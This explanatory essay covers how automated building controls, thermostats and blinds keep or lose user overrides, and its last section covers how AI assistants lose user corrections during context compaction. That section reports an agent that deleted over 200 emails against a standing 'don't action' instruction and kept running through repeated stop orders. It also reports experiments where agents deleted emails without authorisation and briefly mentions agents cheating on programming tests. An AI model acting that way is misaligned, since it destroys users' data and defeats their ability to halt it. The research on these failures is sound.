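Large buildings have a more formal way to keep a user's command while something more urgent overrules it. BACnet is a standard protocol that lets the parts of a building's control system communicate. ASHRAE, an American engineering society for heating, cooling and ventilation, publishes it. The same equipment may receive commands from several sources. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician.

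ASHRAE (2025) quotes the relevant clause of the standard in an official interpretation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each value that several parties can command, such as whether a fan is on or off, has a list of sixteen slots. Slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest.
2. A party that wants to control the fan writes its command into the slot for its priority level. A slot with no command contains a null value, which means "nothing here".
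3. The system continuously checks the list and obeys the command in the highest slot that is not null.
4. To withdraw a command, the party writes null into the same slot. Engineers call this relinquishing it.

If all sixteen slots are null, the fan takes a preset value called Relinquish_Default, as the OPC Foundation explains.

Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* assigns level 1 to manual life-safety commands, level 2 to automatic ones, level 5 to protecting critical equipment, level 6 to enforcing minimum running and resting times, and level 8 to a manual operator's commands. The building's engineers can assign most of the other levels. Beckhoff's *Priority controller*, for example, puts the ordinary control program at level 15 and a person working at the control cabinet at level 7, one priority higher than an operator at a computer.

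Suppose a ventilation fan is off by default. The schedule writes at level 15, the operator at level 8 and the fire system at level 2. On Monday morning, the operator turns the fan off because it is rattling. In the afternoon, the fire system starts it to extract smoke.

| Time | Event | Level 2 (fire) | Level 8 (operator) | Level 15 (schedule) | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 06:00 | No commands | null | null | null | Off, by default |
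| Mon 07:00 | Schedule writes on | null | null | On | On |
| Mon 10:00 | Operator writes off | null | Off | On | Off |
| Mon 14:00 | Fire system writes on | On | Off | On | On |
| Mon 14:30 | Fire system writes null | null | Off | On | Off |
| Mon 18:00 | Schedule writes off | null | Off | Off | Off |
| Tue 07:00 | Schedule writes on | null | Off | On | Off |
| Tue 09:00 | Operator writes null | null | null | On | On |

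The fire system took precedence over the operator's override for half an hour but did not erase it. When it withdrew its command, the fan turned off again without the operator doing anything. The same approach would solve the problem of the blind in the wind, because the user's position would stay on the list until the gust had passed.

The same persistence caused the trouble on Tuesday. At seven o'clock the schedule sent the command to start the fan, but the operator's command from Monday kept it off. The sixteen slots rank commands by importance, not age, and the procedure has no timer. If the operator had gone on holiday on Monday evening, the fan would have stayed off until somebody else found the command and withdrew it.

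Withdrawing a command is also different from giving the opposite one. An operator who finds the fan off on Tuesday might switch it on, which writes "on" at level 8. The fan starts and the problem seems fixed, but the schedule still has no control, so the fan will run all night. Only a null at level 8 gives control back to the schedule.

Each slot holds a single command, so if two operators both write at level 8, the second command replaces the first. The first does not come back when the second is withdrawn. Under the standard, a command sent without a priority goes in at level 16. In the example, an app that sent "off" without a priority would have no effect during the day, because the schedule's "on" at level 15 outranks it.

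Some values have no list of slots. According to Siemens, a new command to one of these overwrites the present value, so there is no earlier command to return to. Under ASHRAE's standard, if somebody tries to withdraw a command from a value that has no slots and cannot be null, the device leaves the value unchanged but reports success. This spares software from handling pointless errors, but it could mislead an operator into thinking the command had been withdrawn. In June 2025 ASHRAE agreed that the standard should have limited this behaviour to values for which a list of slots is optional.

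### Forgotten overrides

An operator can find an old command only if the software displays it. *Controlling BACnet priority levels* describes a building-control interface that turns an icon orange when there is a command at level 8 or higher. This helps anyone who opens the right screen, but the colour is the same whether a colleague entered the command that morning or two years ago.

Home users have a similar problem with indefinite holds. Mysa's *Modes and Holds*, a support page from August 2026, advises people whose thermostat doesn't seem to be following its schedule to check whether a hold is active. A forgotten hold, like a silent reversion, can look like a fault. Mysa reduces the risk by prompting users at every change to choose how long the new setting should last. With Google's hold feature, anyone who tries to change the temperature during a hold gets a message that they must end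 it first, which makes a forgotten hold hard to miss.

The best field evidence of forgotten settings comes from office blinds. *Lightswitch-2002* (Reinhart, 2004) reviews studies with conflicting findings on how often people reopen them. In two studies, occupants of single offices left their blinds untouched for weeks or months. In two others, some occupants raised them daily, either when they arrived in the morning or when they left. The British trade magazine *Building* reports that people adjust blinds when glare or heat threatens but rarely readjust them afterward, so the lights stay on unnecessarily.

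An override that lasts too long can waste a lot of daylight. Reinhart simulated a south-facing office in Toronto whose occupant needs 500 lux at the desk. With the blinds always up, daylight alone was enough for 89% of working hours. With the blinds always down and the slats steeply tilted, it was enough for 31%. If somebody lowered the blinds against the sun one morning in March and then forgot them, the share would gradually fall from 89% towards 31%.

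In the simulation, people also forgot to switch off lamps that were hard to notice in daylight. Some offices have lamps that dim automatically as daylight increases but that people must switch off by hand. An occupant who opens the blinds every morning often leaves while the room is bright and the dimmed lamps are barely visible, so the lamps stay on all evening. In the model, this person could use more electricity than a colleague who kept the blinds shut all year. Dimming saved between 0% and 60% of the lighting energy, depending on how reliably people switched the lamps off. These results are simulated, but Reinhart based the model's behaviour patterns on observations of real offices.

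The blinds in those field studies were mostly manual, so nobody was overriding an automatic system. The studies do show that people forget a setting once it stops bothering them. An automatic timer is meant for that situation, because it raises the blind after the sun has moved on, when occupants are least likely to notice that they have left it down.

Permanent thermostat overrides appear to be less common in homes than Carrier's 2003 count of 53% in hold seems to suggest. Brent Huchuk and colleagues (2021) studied 20,000 ecobee thermostats. In that study, according to *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024), only a small proportion of the data showed behaviour that raised energy use, and then by 2 to 4%. Huchuk added in an ASHRAE Journal interview, *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021),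 that only a small subset of users had their thermostat continuously overridden and never changed the setpoint.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look because they counted different things. Carrier counted every thermostat in hold, which could include one adjusted an hour earlier. Huchuk's small subset included only thermostats that stayed in hold continuously and whose users never changed the temperature. The ecobee thermostats also offered timed holds, and people who buy a smart thermostat and donate its data are probably more attentive than most.

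An increase of 2 to 4% in a few homes is a weak argument for shortening everyone's overrides. If one household in ten behaved this way and used 4% more energy, the group's total would rise by 0.4%. Huchuk advised that engineers may do better to soften the effects of overrides than to prevent them. The adjustments are also small. In the Quebec homes that Kaspar and colleagues studied, the average override changed the setpoint by about 0.5 °C, and holds on these thermostats usually lasted two to four hours.

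But those low figures come partly from the timers. If most holds end by themselves after a few hours, they will add little to energy use, and the figures are weak evidence of what would happen if every hold lasted until someone cancelled it. Huchuk recognised the problem and said the obvious next study was a comparison with another manufacturer's thermostats, preferably ones with different default hold lengths.

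The figures for homes also don't apply to large buildings. A household that forgets a hold can notice the mistake from the temperature or the bill. A fan that runs all night in an empty office disturbs nobody, and the operator who left it on doesn't pay for the electricity.

Even in homes, people can leave a setting alone for years. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) analysed ecobee data from 1,263 Californian households between 2017 and 2025. The largest group, 63.4% of the sample, used only the thermostat's three default schedules (Home, Sleep and Away). This group's setpoints did not drift from year to year or shift detectably in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home all day. The paper concludes that these households set up the thermostat at installation and never returned to it.

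That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. An average over 801 households can stay level while some turn the heating up and others turn it down. A household can also keep the name "Home" but change the temperature behind it. The homes were newer, larger and richer than average, and all had thermostats from one manufacturer. Still, the findings of Méndez and colleagues make it likely that many people never revisit a default. If so, most customers will live for years with the manufacturer's default hold length, even if a menu offers other options.

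### When people switch the automation off

Ending overrides quickly limits the harm when users forget them, but it can push users towards a more drastic override. The usual evidence is the Dutch study by Meerbeek and colleagues, in which most offices ended up with the blinds' automatic mode switched off. That override never expires, and it applies to every future movement of the blinds, whatever the weather.

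Short overrides give people a reason to switch the automatic mode off. Suppose the sun is on a window from noon until five, and a controller lowers the blind whenever an override runs out. A person who wants the view has to raise the blind five times if overrides last one hour, three times if they last two hours, and once if they last until midnight. Switching the automatic mode off also takes one action, and it works for every later afternoon as well.

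That choice may use much more energy. Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, fed the recorded blind movements into a simulation of the building. Occupants who kept the automatic mode needed about a third as much energy for heating and cooling as those who worked the blinds by hand (871 against 2,573, in the paper's units of watts per day). If a short timer leads people to turn off the automatic mode, it could waste far more energy than it saves.

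The study cannot show that short overrides caused occupants to switch off the automatic mode. Everyone had the same system in the same building, so there was no comparison group with longer overrides. Occupants may instead have disliked the noise, the loss of the view or when the blinds came down. Some may have switched the automatic mode off in the first week, before the override timer had annoyed them. Meerbeek and colleagues identified four types of user with different motives, which makes a single cause less likely.

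The study's figure of 73.6% also needs careful reading. It is the share of all blind movements that users started, not the share of automatic movements that they reversed. Once the automatic mode is off in an office, nearly every movement there has to be manual, so a high share follows from the switching off and is not separate evidence of discontent. The blinds moved only 0.86 times per office per day. Hours of sunshine accounted for about an eighth of the variation in users lowering the blinds, with a correlation of 0.354.

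Reinhart and Voss's study of ten German offices, *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, offers more direct evidence of what people reverse. Occupants accepted automatic opening of the blinds more readily than automatic closing. When the system lowered the blinds to keep out the sun, occupants raised them again 88% of the time, a figure from the study cited in *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights* (Lolli, Nocente and colleagues, 2019).

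These people all used the blinds themselves to avoid direct sunlight above 50 watts per square metre and to limit solar gains above about 450, so they apparently objected to when or how far the system closed the blinds, not to closing them at all. A timer of any length handles this badly. When it runs out, the controller will close the blind again under the same conditions, and at a rejection rate of 88%, the occupant will almost certainly reverse it again. The overrides would stop only if the closing rule changed.

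The difference between opening and closing suggests that the two could have different waiting times. An occupant who raised a blind is likely to object when it comes down again, so that override should last longer. An occupant who lowered it against glare will probably not mind if it rises once the sun has gone, and may well have forgotten lowering it. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten offices in one country more than twenty years ago, but it fits Reinhart's findings on blinds that stay down for weeks.

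Lolli and colleagues tested what happens when a system doesn't allow overrides. Eleven people worked in two identical test rooms in Trondheim over 19 days. In one room a computer controlled the blind and the ceiling lights, and the occupant could adjust only a desk lamp. In the other room the occupant controlled everything. People rated the light neutral 67% of the time in the automatic room and 81% of the time in the manual one. They rated it too bright 22% of the time in the automatic room and 3% of the time in the manual one.

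Part of that gap comes from the rule used to control the blind, which came down only when the desk received more than 3,000 lux. The researchers set the limit this high because the fabric was very dark and a lower limit kept triggering the ceiling lights. They expected the high limit might increase glare. An occupant with an override could have lowered the blind at 2,000 lux and avoided the problem. The experiment supports giving people an override, but it can't show how long one should last.

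In Guillemin's trial in Lausanne, the closest thing to a test of waiting times, the non-adaptive system waited an hour longer after a blind override than the adaptive one, yet users rejected it more often. The systems differed in other ways too, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the waiting time. But the extra hour was clearly not enough to make people accept a system that then went back to the same behaviour.

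A better test would give similar offices the same blinds and closing rule, and randomly assign each office a timer of one hour, four hours or the rest of the day. If short timers make people turn off the automatic mode, people in the offices with one-hour timers should turn it off first. If all three groups turn it off at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be the closing rule itself.

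## When the system also serves someone else's goal

Automatic blinds close in strong sun partly to save energy on cooling. If an occupant keeps raising them, the controller's estimate of what the occupant wants may be wrong. Or the estimate may be accurate, and the controller closes the blinds anyway because its rules also give weight to saving energy. More evidence about the occupant can correct a wrong estimate, but it won't change the weights, such as the price on discomfort in Mozer's house.

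A reversion looks the same to the user whether it comes from a misreading or from another goal, but a long record can help separate the two causes. Misreadings should leave a room too warm about as often as too cool. If nearly all the reversions save energy, the system is probably also serving another goal.

### Who else can change a setting

Other occupants use the same dial or app, and the dial doesn't record who turned it. The manufacturer writes the learning rule and can add features to thermostats already installed.

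An electricity utility usually reaches the thermostat through the manufacturer. Under Google's agreement for its Rush Hour Rewards programme, the utility notifies Google, and Google's servers then send the thermostat a new setpoint. EnergyHub (2026), which runs such schemes for utilities, describes a similar route through the device maker's operations centre in its programme terms. The manufacturer may also decide how much to change the setpoint. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty) reports that each thermostat brand in Sacramento uses its own algorithm, so two neighbours in the same scheme can get different temperatures.

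A building's owner or manager can set limits, issue commands through the priority levels of a large building's control system, or enroll the building in a utility's program. One-Stop Efficiency Shop's *Common questions about ecobee3 lite smart thermostats* (2020) describes an offer of free thermostats to businesses that let the utility Xcel Energy adjust them for up to four hours at a time on very hot days. The person who accepts the offer agrees to these adjustments on behalf of everyone who works there.

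### Savings that households undid

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised experiments with 1,385 California households that had volunteered for a free smart thermostat. Half were offered one, and installers fitted it in 73% of those homes. The rest kept their old thermostats.

The new thermostat favoured saving energy. Its app compared a household's settings with those of similar homes. When someone overrode the schedule with a more efficient temperature, it offered to make the change permanent. The paper mentions no such offer for less efficient temperatures. Users could therefore easily make an energy-saving override permanent, but apparently had no equally easy way to keep a temperature they chose for comfort.

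Engineering models predicted that these households would save 1.3% of their electricity and 4.0% of their gas. Over 18 months of data, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% range for electricity runs from a saving of almost 4% to an increase of almost 4%, so the experiments can't rule out the predicted 1.3% saving. The range for gas runs from a 2.2% saving to a 5.6% increase, which rules out the predicted 4.0% saving.

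To find out why, Brandon and colleagues examined thermostat logs, mostly from the Northern California homes. The typical schedule was about as efficient as the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules nearly 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

The logs are weaker evidence than the experiments. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, but they may have been thriftier to begin with, and the paper warns against reading the difference as causal. Households that seldom overrode did not use significantly less gas. Only the 10% that overrode most differed clearly from the control group, using about a third more gas. Overrides probably explain part of the missing savings, but the study can't show how much.

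The paper likens these households to patients who don't take their prescribed medicine. That comparison assumes the households wanted the thermostat to save energy. Some may have wanted an easier way to be warm, and the thermostat worked for them.

### What eco+ achieved

The manufacturer ecobee introduced a set of energy-saving features called eco+ in 2019. One of them raises the cooling setpoint by 1 to 4 °F (about 0.5 to 2 °C) at peak times, when electricity is expensive. The user sets its strength on a scale from 1 (off) to 5, and the default is 4.

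Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, tested this feature on 2,133 thermostats in Ontario, where most households already paid more for electricity in the afternoon. In August 2019, ecobee invited the users of 1,319 of these thermostats, chosen at random, to join eco+ and did not invite the other 814. Only 367 of the invited households activated the price feature, largely because many did not give their electricity supplier or tariff during setup. The researchers used the random invitation to estimate the feature's effect on the households that activated it.

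Between 11 am and 5 pm, the feature raised the setpoint by an average of 1.68 °F (just under 1 °C). Air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes an hour, a cut of 88% compared with the control group. Each household saved about C$0.22 to C$0.29 a day.

People overrode their thermostats during peak hours on about 5% of summer days. That figure includes households without eco+, so it shows how often people wanted more cooling in the afternoon, not how often they rejected the feature. During an override, the setpoint was no longer measurably higher than in the control group, so the user's command took full effect. The feature still saved energy because overrides were rare.

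Few households turned eco+ off for good. Of the 1,151 enrolled, 76 had moved the scale to 1 by the following January, and another 100 had chosen 1 at the start. Of the 318 that changed their setting, 45% gave the automation more freedom. The other 72% of enrolled households kept their first choice, which could reflect contentment or neglect.

The override counts in the two studies are not comparable. Brandon and colleagues counted every temporary change, at any hour and mostly in autumn and winter. Blonz and colleagues counted only days on which someone asked for more cooling between 11 am and 5 pm, and left out days when a hold was already running at 10 am.

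The discomfort was also uneven. In the third of homes most often occupied during the day, the temperature moved a further 0.4 to 1.0 °F from the household's preferred temperature, defined as its average setpoint for the same hour in July. The other two-thirds had no detectable loss of comfort. But if many people never revisit their schedules, as Méndez and colleagues concluded about most of their Californian sample, the July setpoint may be a poor measure of what people wanted.

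### Demand-response events

The eco+ feature follows a daily price pattern, while in a demand-response event a utility adjusts many thermostats for a few hours to reduce peak load on the grid. The Sacramento scheme runs up to 15 events each summer, lasting up to four hours each, and customers can always override them. Liddell and colleagues explain that the savings fade during an event because houses warm up to the new setpoint and the air conditioners start again, while some people get too hot and restore their usual temperature.

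Estimates of how often people override differ widely. Sarran and colleagues, in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021), analysed 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019 and found an override rate of 12.9%. The average event began at around 3 pm and lasted three hours. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) used data volunteered by ecobee owners, who overrode 35% of events.

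Longer events give people more time to override, but a rough calculation suggests that length alone can't explain the gap. If 12.9% of people override within three hours at a steady rate, it would take more than nine hours to reach 35%, and Sacramento's events last four hours at most.

The people and the weather probably matter more. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended on how often occupants normally changed the setpoint, the outdoor temperature, their experience of earlier events and the length of the event. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 US households, adds housing type and a history of overriding. A sample with more habitual overriders would therefore give a higher figure. The studies may also have defined overrides differently. For example, one might count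 a half-degree change in the last ten minutes while another might not. Neither percentage is a good forecast for another utility's customers.

Even the lower figure gives utilities reason to worry. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023) bases its title's conclusion on observed overrides combined with models of homes and the Californian grid. Craig and Vaishnav describe a similar analysis in *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*, using data from 403 ecobee thermostats, a small sample for a statewide conclusion.

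Overrides by a minority of homes can have a large effect because a grid needs enough power at its worst moment, not just on average. Sacramento's scheme earns credit towards the utility's reserve capacity based on the hour with the smallest reduction in demand. In the four-hour events of 2024 when all thermostats changed together, the reduction averaged 0.70 kW per home but was 0.34 kW in the weakest hour. Overrides caused only part of that drop, but each one that lasts into the final hour lowers the figure used to set the credit.

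A scheme can still be useful when people override it. In *Effects of Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior on Residential Demand Response*, simulated occupants overrode about 21% of winter events, but electricity use at peak times still fell by 17%.

### A lockout in Colorado

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado found they could not turn down their thermostats. KOA's *Power Company Took Over Customers' Thermostats Due To Energy Emergency* (2022) reports that a power plant unit had failed during a heatwave. All of them belonged to Xcel's AC Rewards scheme, which had run for six years without Xcel blocking overrides.

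Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico was at his partner's home in Arvada, where the thermostat was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C) while it was about 90 °F (32 °C) outside. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C).

Customers had received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and an Xcel vice president said they had agreed to give up some control in return. Two years earlier, the One-Stop Efficiency Shop leaflet for businesses had promised that customers could opt out of as many "voluntary events" as they needed. The word "voluntary" hinted that customers could not opt out of some events, but few readers would have guessed this.

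Talarico said he had no idea a lock was possible. He had solar panels and a smart thermostat to save energy, but he had not meant to hand over this much control.

Other promises are simpler. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* states that the utility "will never override your decision to opt out of an event". In August 2026 Xcel Energy also told customers on its scheme's enrolment page that they could opt out of "any event, any time". Any exception in the full terms would surprise someone who had read only that page.

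### May a system discount an override to save energy?

Many people want both comfort and lower bills. A designer could argue that when an override conflicts with the user's own wish to save energy, the system may give it less weight. The argument needs four premises:

1. The user has said that they want to save energy.
2. They gave informed consent to losing some comfort for it.
3. They can still insist on their own setting.
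4. The system discloses when it has put energy first.

Joining an energy-saving scheme is weak evidence that a customer wants to save energy. According to PolitiFact, Smart Savers Texas gave customers an entry in a $5,000 sweepstake each time they went through an energy-saving event, so a customer could have joined just for the prize.

Someone who sincerely wants to save may still want a cooler room on a hot afternoon. An eco+ user who overrides the feature gives up at most about 25 Canadian cents that day. They can reasonably decide that the comfort is worth it and still want the feature to run tomorrow. Brandon's households wrote efficient schedules and then overrode them. It isn't obvious that the schedules reflected what people wanted better than the overrides did, since people wrote the schedules before they knew how the room would feel.

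Prices can leave that decision with the user. In Sacramento some customers pay an extra 50 cents per kWh during events and a slightly lower rate at other times in summer. From 2023 to 2025 they cut their load by an average of 0.98 kW, compared with 0.74 kW for customers whose thermostats the utility controlled without the extra charge. The utility had mostly recruited people whose usage suited the tariff, so the price may not explain the difference. But customers can look up a price and decide whether to pay it, which they can't do with a weight inside a learning rule.

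Consent is a problem in any building with more than one person. Google's agreement requires the utility's account holder to accept it, and it automatically enrols any thermostat added later at the same address. The account holder's partner, children and lodgers don't have to agree. Talarico's surprise is easier to understand because the home was his partner's.

Consent is also limited in scope. A person who accepts a few warm hours on a few summer days hasn't agreed to a learning rule that gives their cooling requests less weight all year.

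The right to insist is well established for events. Google lets people override with a turn of the dial, although under its terms for British Columbia they may lose their reward. Xcel reserved the right to remove businesses that opted out often. Both conditions seem fair if people know about them, since the payment is for cooperating. IBPSA-USA's *How can we make demand response programs more attractive to residential customers* argues that people who feel comfortable and respected are more likely to stay enrolled. In Sacramento, where overriding is always possible, only 6% of ordinary participants who answered a survey said they were unlikely to stay. That is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it, because there was no comparison scheme that blocked overrides.

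A learning controller can apply every override and still give comfort so little weight that the user has to repeat the same change each evening. To make the preference last, the user needs a control that changes the weight itself, like the eco+ scale.

The Colorado lock does not satisfy this premise, but a few hot hours may still be justified if the lock helped prevent a blackout, because it then protected other people's cooling as well as the customer's. That argument depends on what customers owe one another, and a company that relies on it should say so at enrolment instead of telling people that they are in complete control.

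Disclosure was the best part of the Colorado case. The message on the thermostats, as quoted in BGR's *22,000 Smart Thermostats In Colorado Locked Over 'Energy Emergency,' Sparking Outrage*, gave the reason for the change, its hours and the basis for it ("because you enrolled in a Community Energy Savings program"). Customers were angry, but they knew what had happened and whom to complain to. Learning systems have disclosed less. Users could not see how much extra weight Nest Labs gave to efficient changes, or that Guillemin had capped increases in brightness.

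The argument therefore justifies a short, announced change that the user can end, but not a hidden weight in a learning rule. Users can't consent to or reject a weight they don't know exists.

A learner should also ignore an override that only restores the schedule. Suppose a utility raises a setpoint from the scheduled 74 °F to 78 °F and the resident turns it back to 74. Recording this as a new preference for more cooling would be a mistake, so the learner's data must include whether a utility event was under way.

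### Whose override should a shared system learn?

The same problem of consent arises between people who share a room, even with no utility involved. Field evidence on such conflicts is thin, but the eco+ results suggest that people at home during the day might be made uncomfortable by a setting someone else chose. The discomfort fell on homes that were occupied during the day, but the thermostat data identify only homes, so the study can't show how often the person at home hadn't chosen the setting.

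A learner that counts overrides favours whoever makes the most. Suppose one person likes 24 °C and another likes 21 °C, and the first is home more and turns the dial three times as often. Averaging all the overrides gives 23.25 °C. Averaging one preference per person gives 22.5 °C, which treats them equally but may suit neither. The per-person average also requires the system to know who made each change. An app with separate accounts could record that, but a dial can't. Following only the latest override avoids the averaging but favours whoever changed the thermostat last.

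If the system also aims to save energy, it will be biased towards the more efficient preference. In winter, that favours the person who wants 21 °C. The household might think the thermostat had learned a compromise when it had given more weight to the cheaper preference.

Separate schedules can help when people are home at different times, but few households seem to make them. Of the 517 schedule names that Méndez and colleagues found, 13 referred to a named person, although people can also divide up the day without naming schedules after anyone.

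When two people in the same room keep reversing each other, as in Guillemin's workshop, their overrides probably reflect a disagreement rather than a shared preference. A sensible policy is to apply the latest override for now, learn from neither person, and ask the household to choose a setting. Somebody may have a strong reason that isn't in the log, such as an illness or a newborn baby, and the people in the room can weigh it much better than a system that counts dial turns.

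## How AI assistants lose a user's correction

An AI assistant can lose a user's correction even when nobody disputes it and it conflicts with no other goal. A thermostat, by comparison, stores the last number entered even when two people disagree about the temperature.

Suppose the owner of a small design firm uses an assistant that can send email. It emails a client about an unpaid invoice, and the owner tells it, "never email clients without asking me". This correction is much clearer than a turn of a dial, because the owner has stated a standing preference and most of its scope. Whether the assistant follows it a month later depends largely on where the instruction is stored by then.

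| Where the correction is | How long it can last | How it can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the context window | The text leaves the window, or the model gives it too little weight |
| A summary of the conversation | Until another summary replaces it | The summary omits it |
| A memory store | Until a person or a program edits or deletes the note | Retrieval misses it, or a newer note contradicts it |
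| A standing instruction file | Until someone edits the file | The session doesn't load the file, or the model gives it too little weight |
| The model's weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | It usually never gets there |

The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes, and they stay the same throughout a conversation. A developer may later train on users' chats, but everyone who uses the model shares its weights, so they are a poor place for a rule about one firm's clients. If the sentence drops out of the other four places, the assistant returns to the behaviour it learned in training, which for this owner meant sending the email.

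### What a summary leaves out

The model can follow the correction as long as the sentence is in its context window. Several models from early 2026 have windows of about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An assistant working by itself can still fill that window, because every email it opens and every tool result goes into it along with the user's messages.

The crudest way to make room is to keep only the latest few turns. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that kept the last five turns and found that this version lost almost every instruction from the start of a long session.

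Most assistants that run for hours use compaction instead. When the session fills most of the context window, typically 90 to 95%, the software has a model summarise the work so far. It then discards the conversation and continues from the summary. After that, the model can see the owner's correction only if the summary includes it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries lose a user's instructions. AI models rebuilt existing programs from scratch in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The first message contained three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Another model checked each summary for the rules. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing model was explicitly told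 to include constraints that should persist.

The models differed greatly in how many of the three rules their summaries omitted. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, and four in five of its summaries contained none of the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

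Losses also slow down as summaries accumulate. The first summary lost about 31% of the rules, and later summaries can't restore a lost rule. If each summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would have been left after the tenth, but about 36% were. The most likely reason is that the average mixes models that lose rules quickly with one that keeps most of them.

These were test tasks with fixed rules. Salle and colleagues instead studied 44 real coding sessions between people and an agent, and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary lost 19% of them. It lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Feature requirements made up 96 of the 269 constraints and the other 173 were split among six categories, so the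 percentages for particular kinds of instruction are probably based on a few dozen cases each. A second AI judge put the overall loss at 24.5%.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can also recover a forgotten feature by rereading the files it has been working on, but nothing in a half-finished program shows what the user told the model not to touch. The design firm's rule can't be recovered by rereading either, because none of the emails the assistant has sent would show that the owner objected.

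This may help explain why a coding agent would restore something a user removed. A user might delete an old login check and tell the agent not to restore it. If a summary then omits that instruction, the agent has only a program without a login check, which looks like a fault to fix. No study appears to have counted how often agents restore what users removed. The closest evidence is the 36.8% figure, which measures lost instructions, not what the agents did afterwards.

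A developer who watches only task scores could miss the problem. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers compacted the context more often, because the scores mainly measured whether the agent finished the work. Lost rules also do not explain all bad behaviour. Agents that cheated in the programming tests started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context.

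### Why some corrections survive

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted 15 instructions, one at a time, into 150 long sessions, 50 each of ordinary chat, work with tools, and online research. Most sessions were about 100,000 tokens long, with the instruction in the first message. On average, compaction preserved 17% of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer sessions, preserved from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of session. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of them.

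That is far below the 81% from the coding sessions, partly because the two teams counted different things. The 81% includes feature requirements and other categories, and the figure for working instructions and prohibitions alone is about 64%. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open-weight models, while the coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users of the coding agent may also have given some instructions shortly before the summary.

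In most of the tests, an instruction near the end of a session was more likely to survive than one near the beginning. Session length also mattered. With sessions of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one setting. When sessions grew to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed roughly the same length, so ten times as much material had to fit into about the same space.

Users can make a correction somewhat more likely to survive by wording it carefully. In the sessions with tools, one combination of model and summary request preserved 9.1% of plainly worded instructions. Adding that the instruction applied "for the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, and calling it an important constraint raised it to 22.0%. Doing both raised it to 24.1%, which still left about three-quarters of the instructions lost.

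### The agent that deleted an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to the AI agent OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers (TechBriefly, 2026).

Yue had asked the assistant to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

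A screenshot shows that she ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Her phone messages had no effect, so she ran to her Mac mini to stop it, "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*.

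During the weeks of good behaviour, the agent obeyed the instruction while it could read it. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, those weeks didn't test what would happen afterwards. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, which were new. The model may have given them too little weight, or the software may not have delivered them while the agent was busy. The explanation that compaction lost the instruction is Yue's own.

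Wang and colleagues tested that diagnosis in a similar situation. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction, with tools to list, read and delete emails. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

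Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). The difference is large, but the sessions were not 100 independent trials. They came from 20 random starting points, each continued with five different messages.

In the other 47 sessions that lost the instruction, the agent deleted nothing. A lost correction does no visible harm until the assistant does what the correction forbade. Even when the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

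### From a note to an action

Compaction matters within one long session. If the owner starts a new conversation the next day, the correction can reach the model only through something that the assistant saved. In a memory store, it has to get through four steps:

1. The assistant writes a note.
2. The note survives later updates to the store.
3. The software retrieves the note when it becomes relevant.
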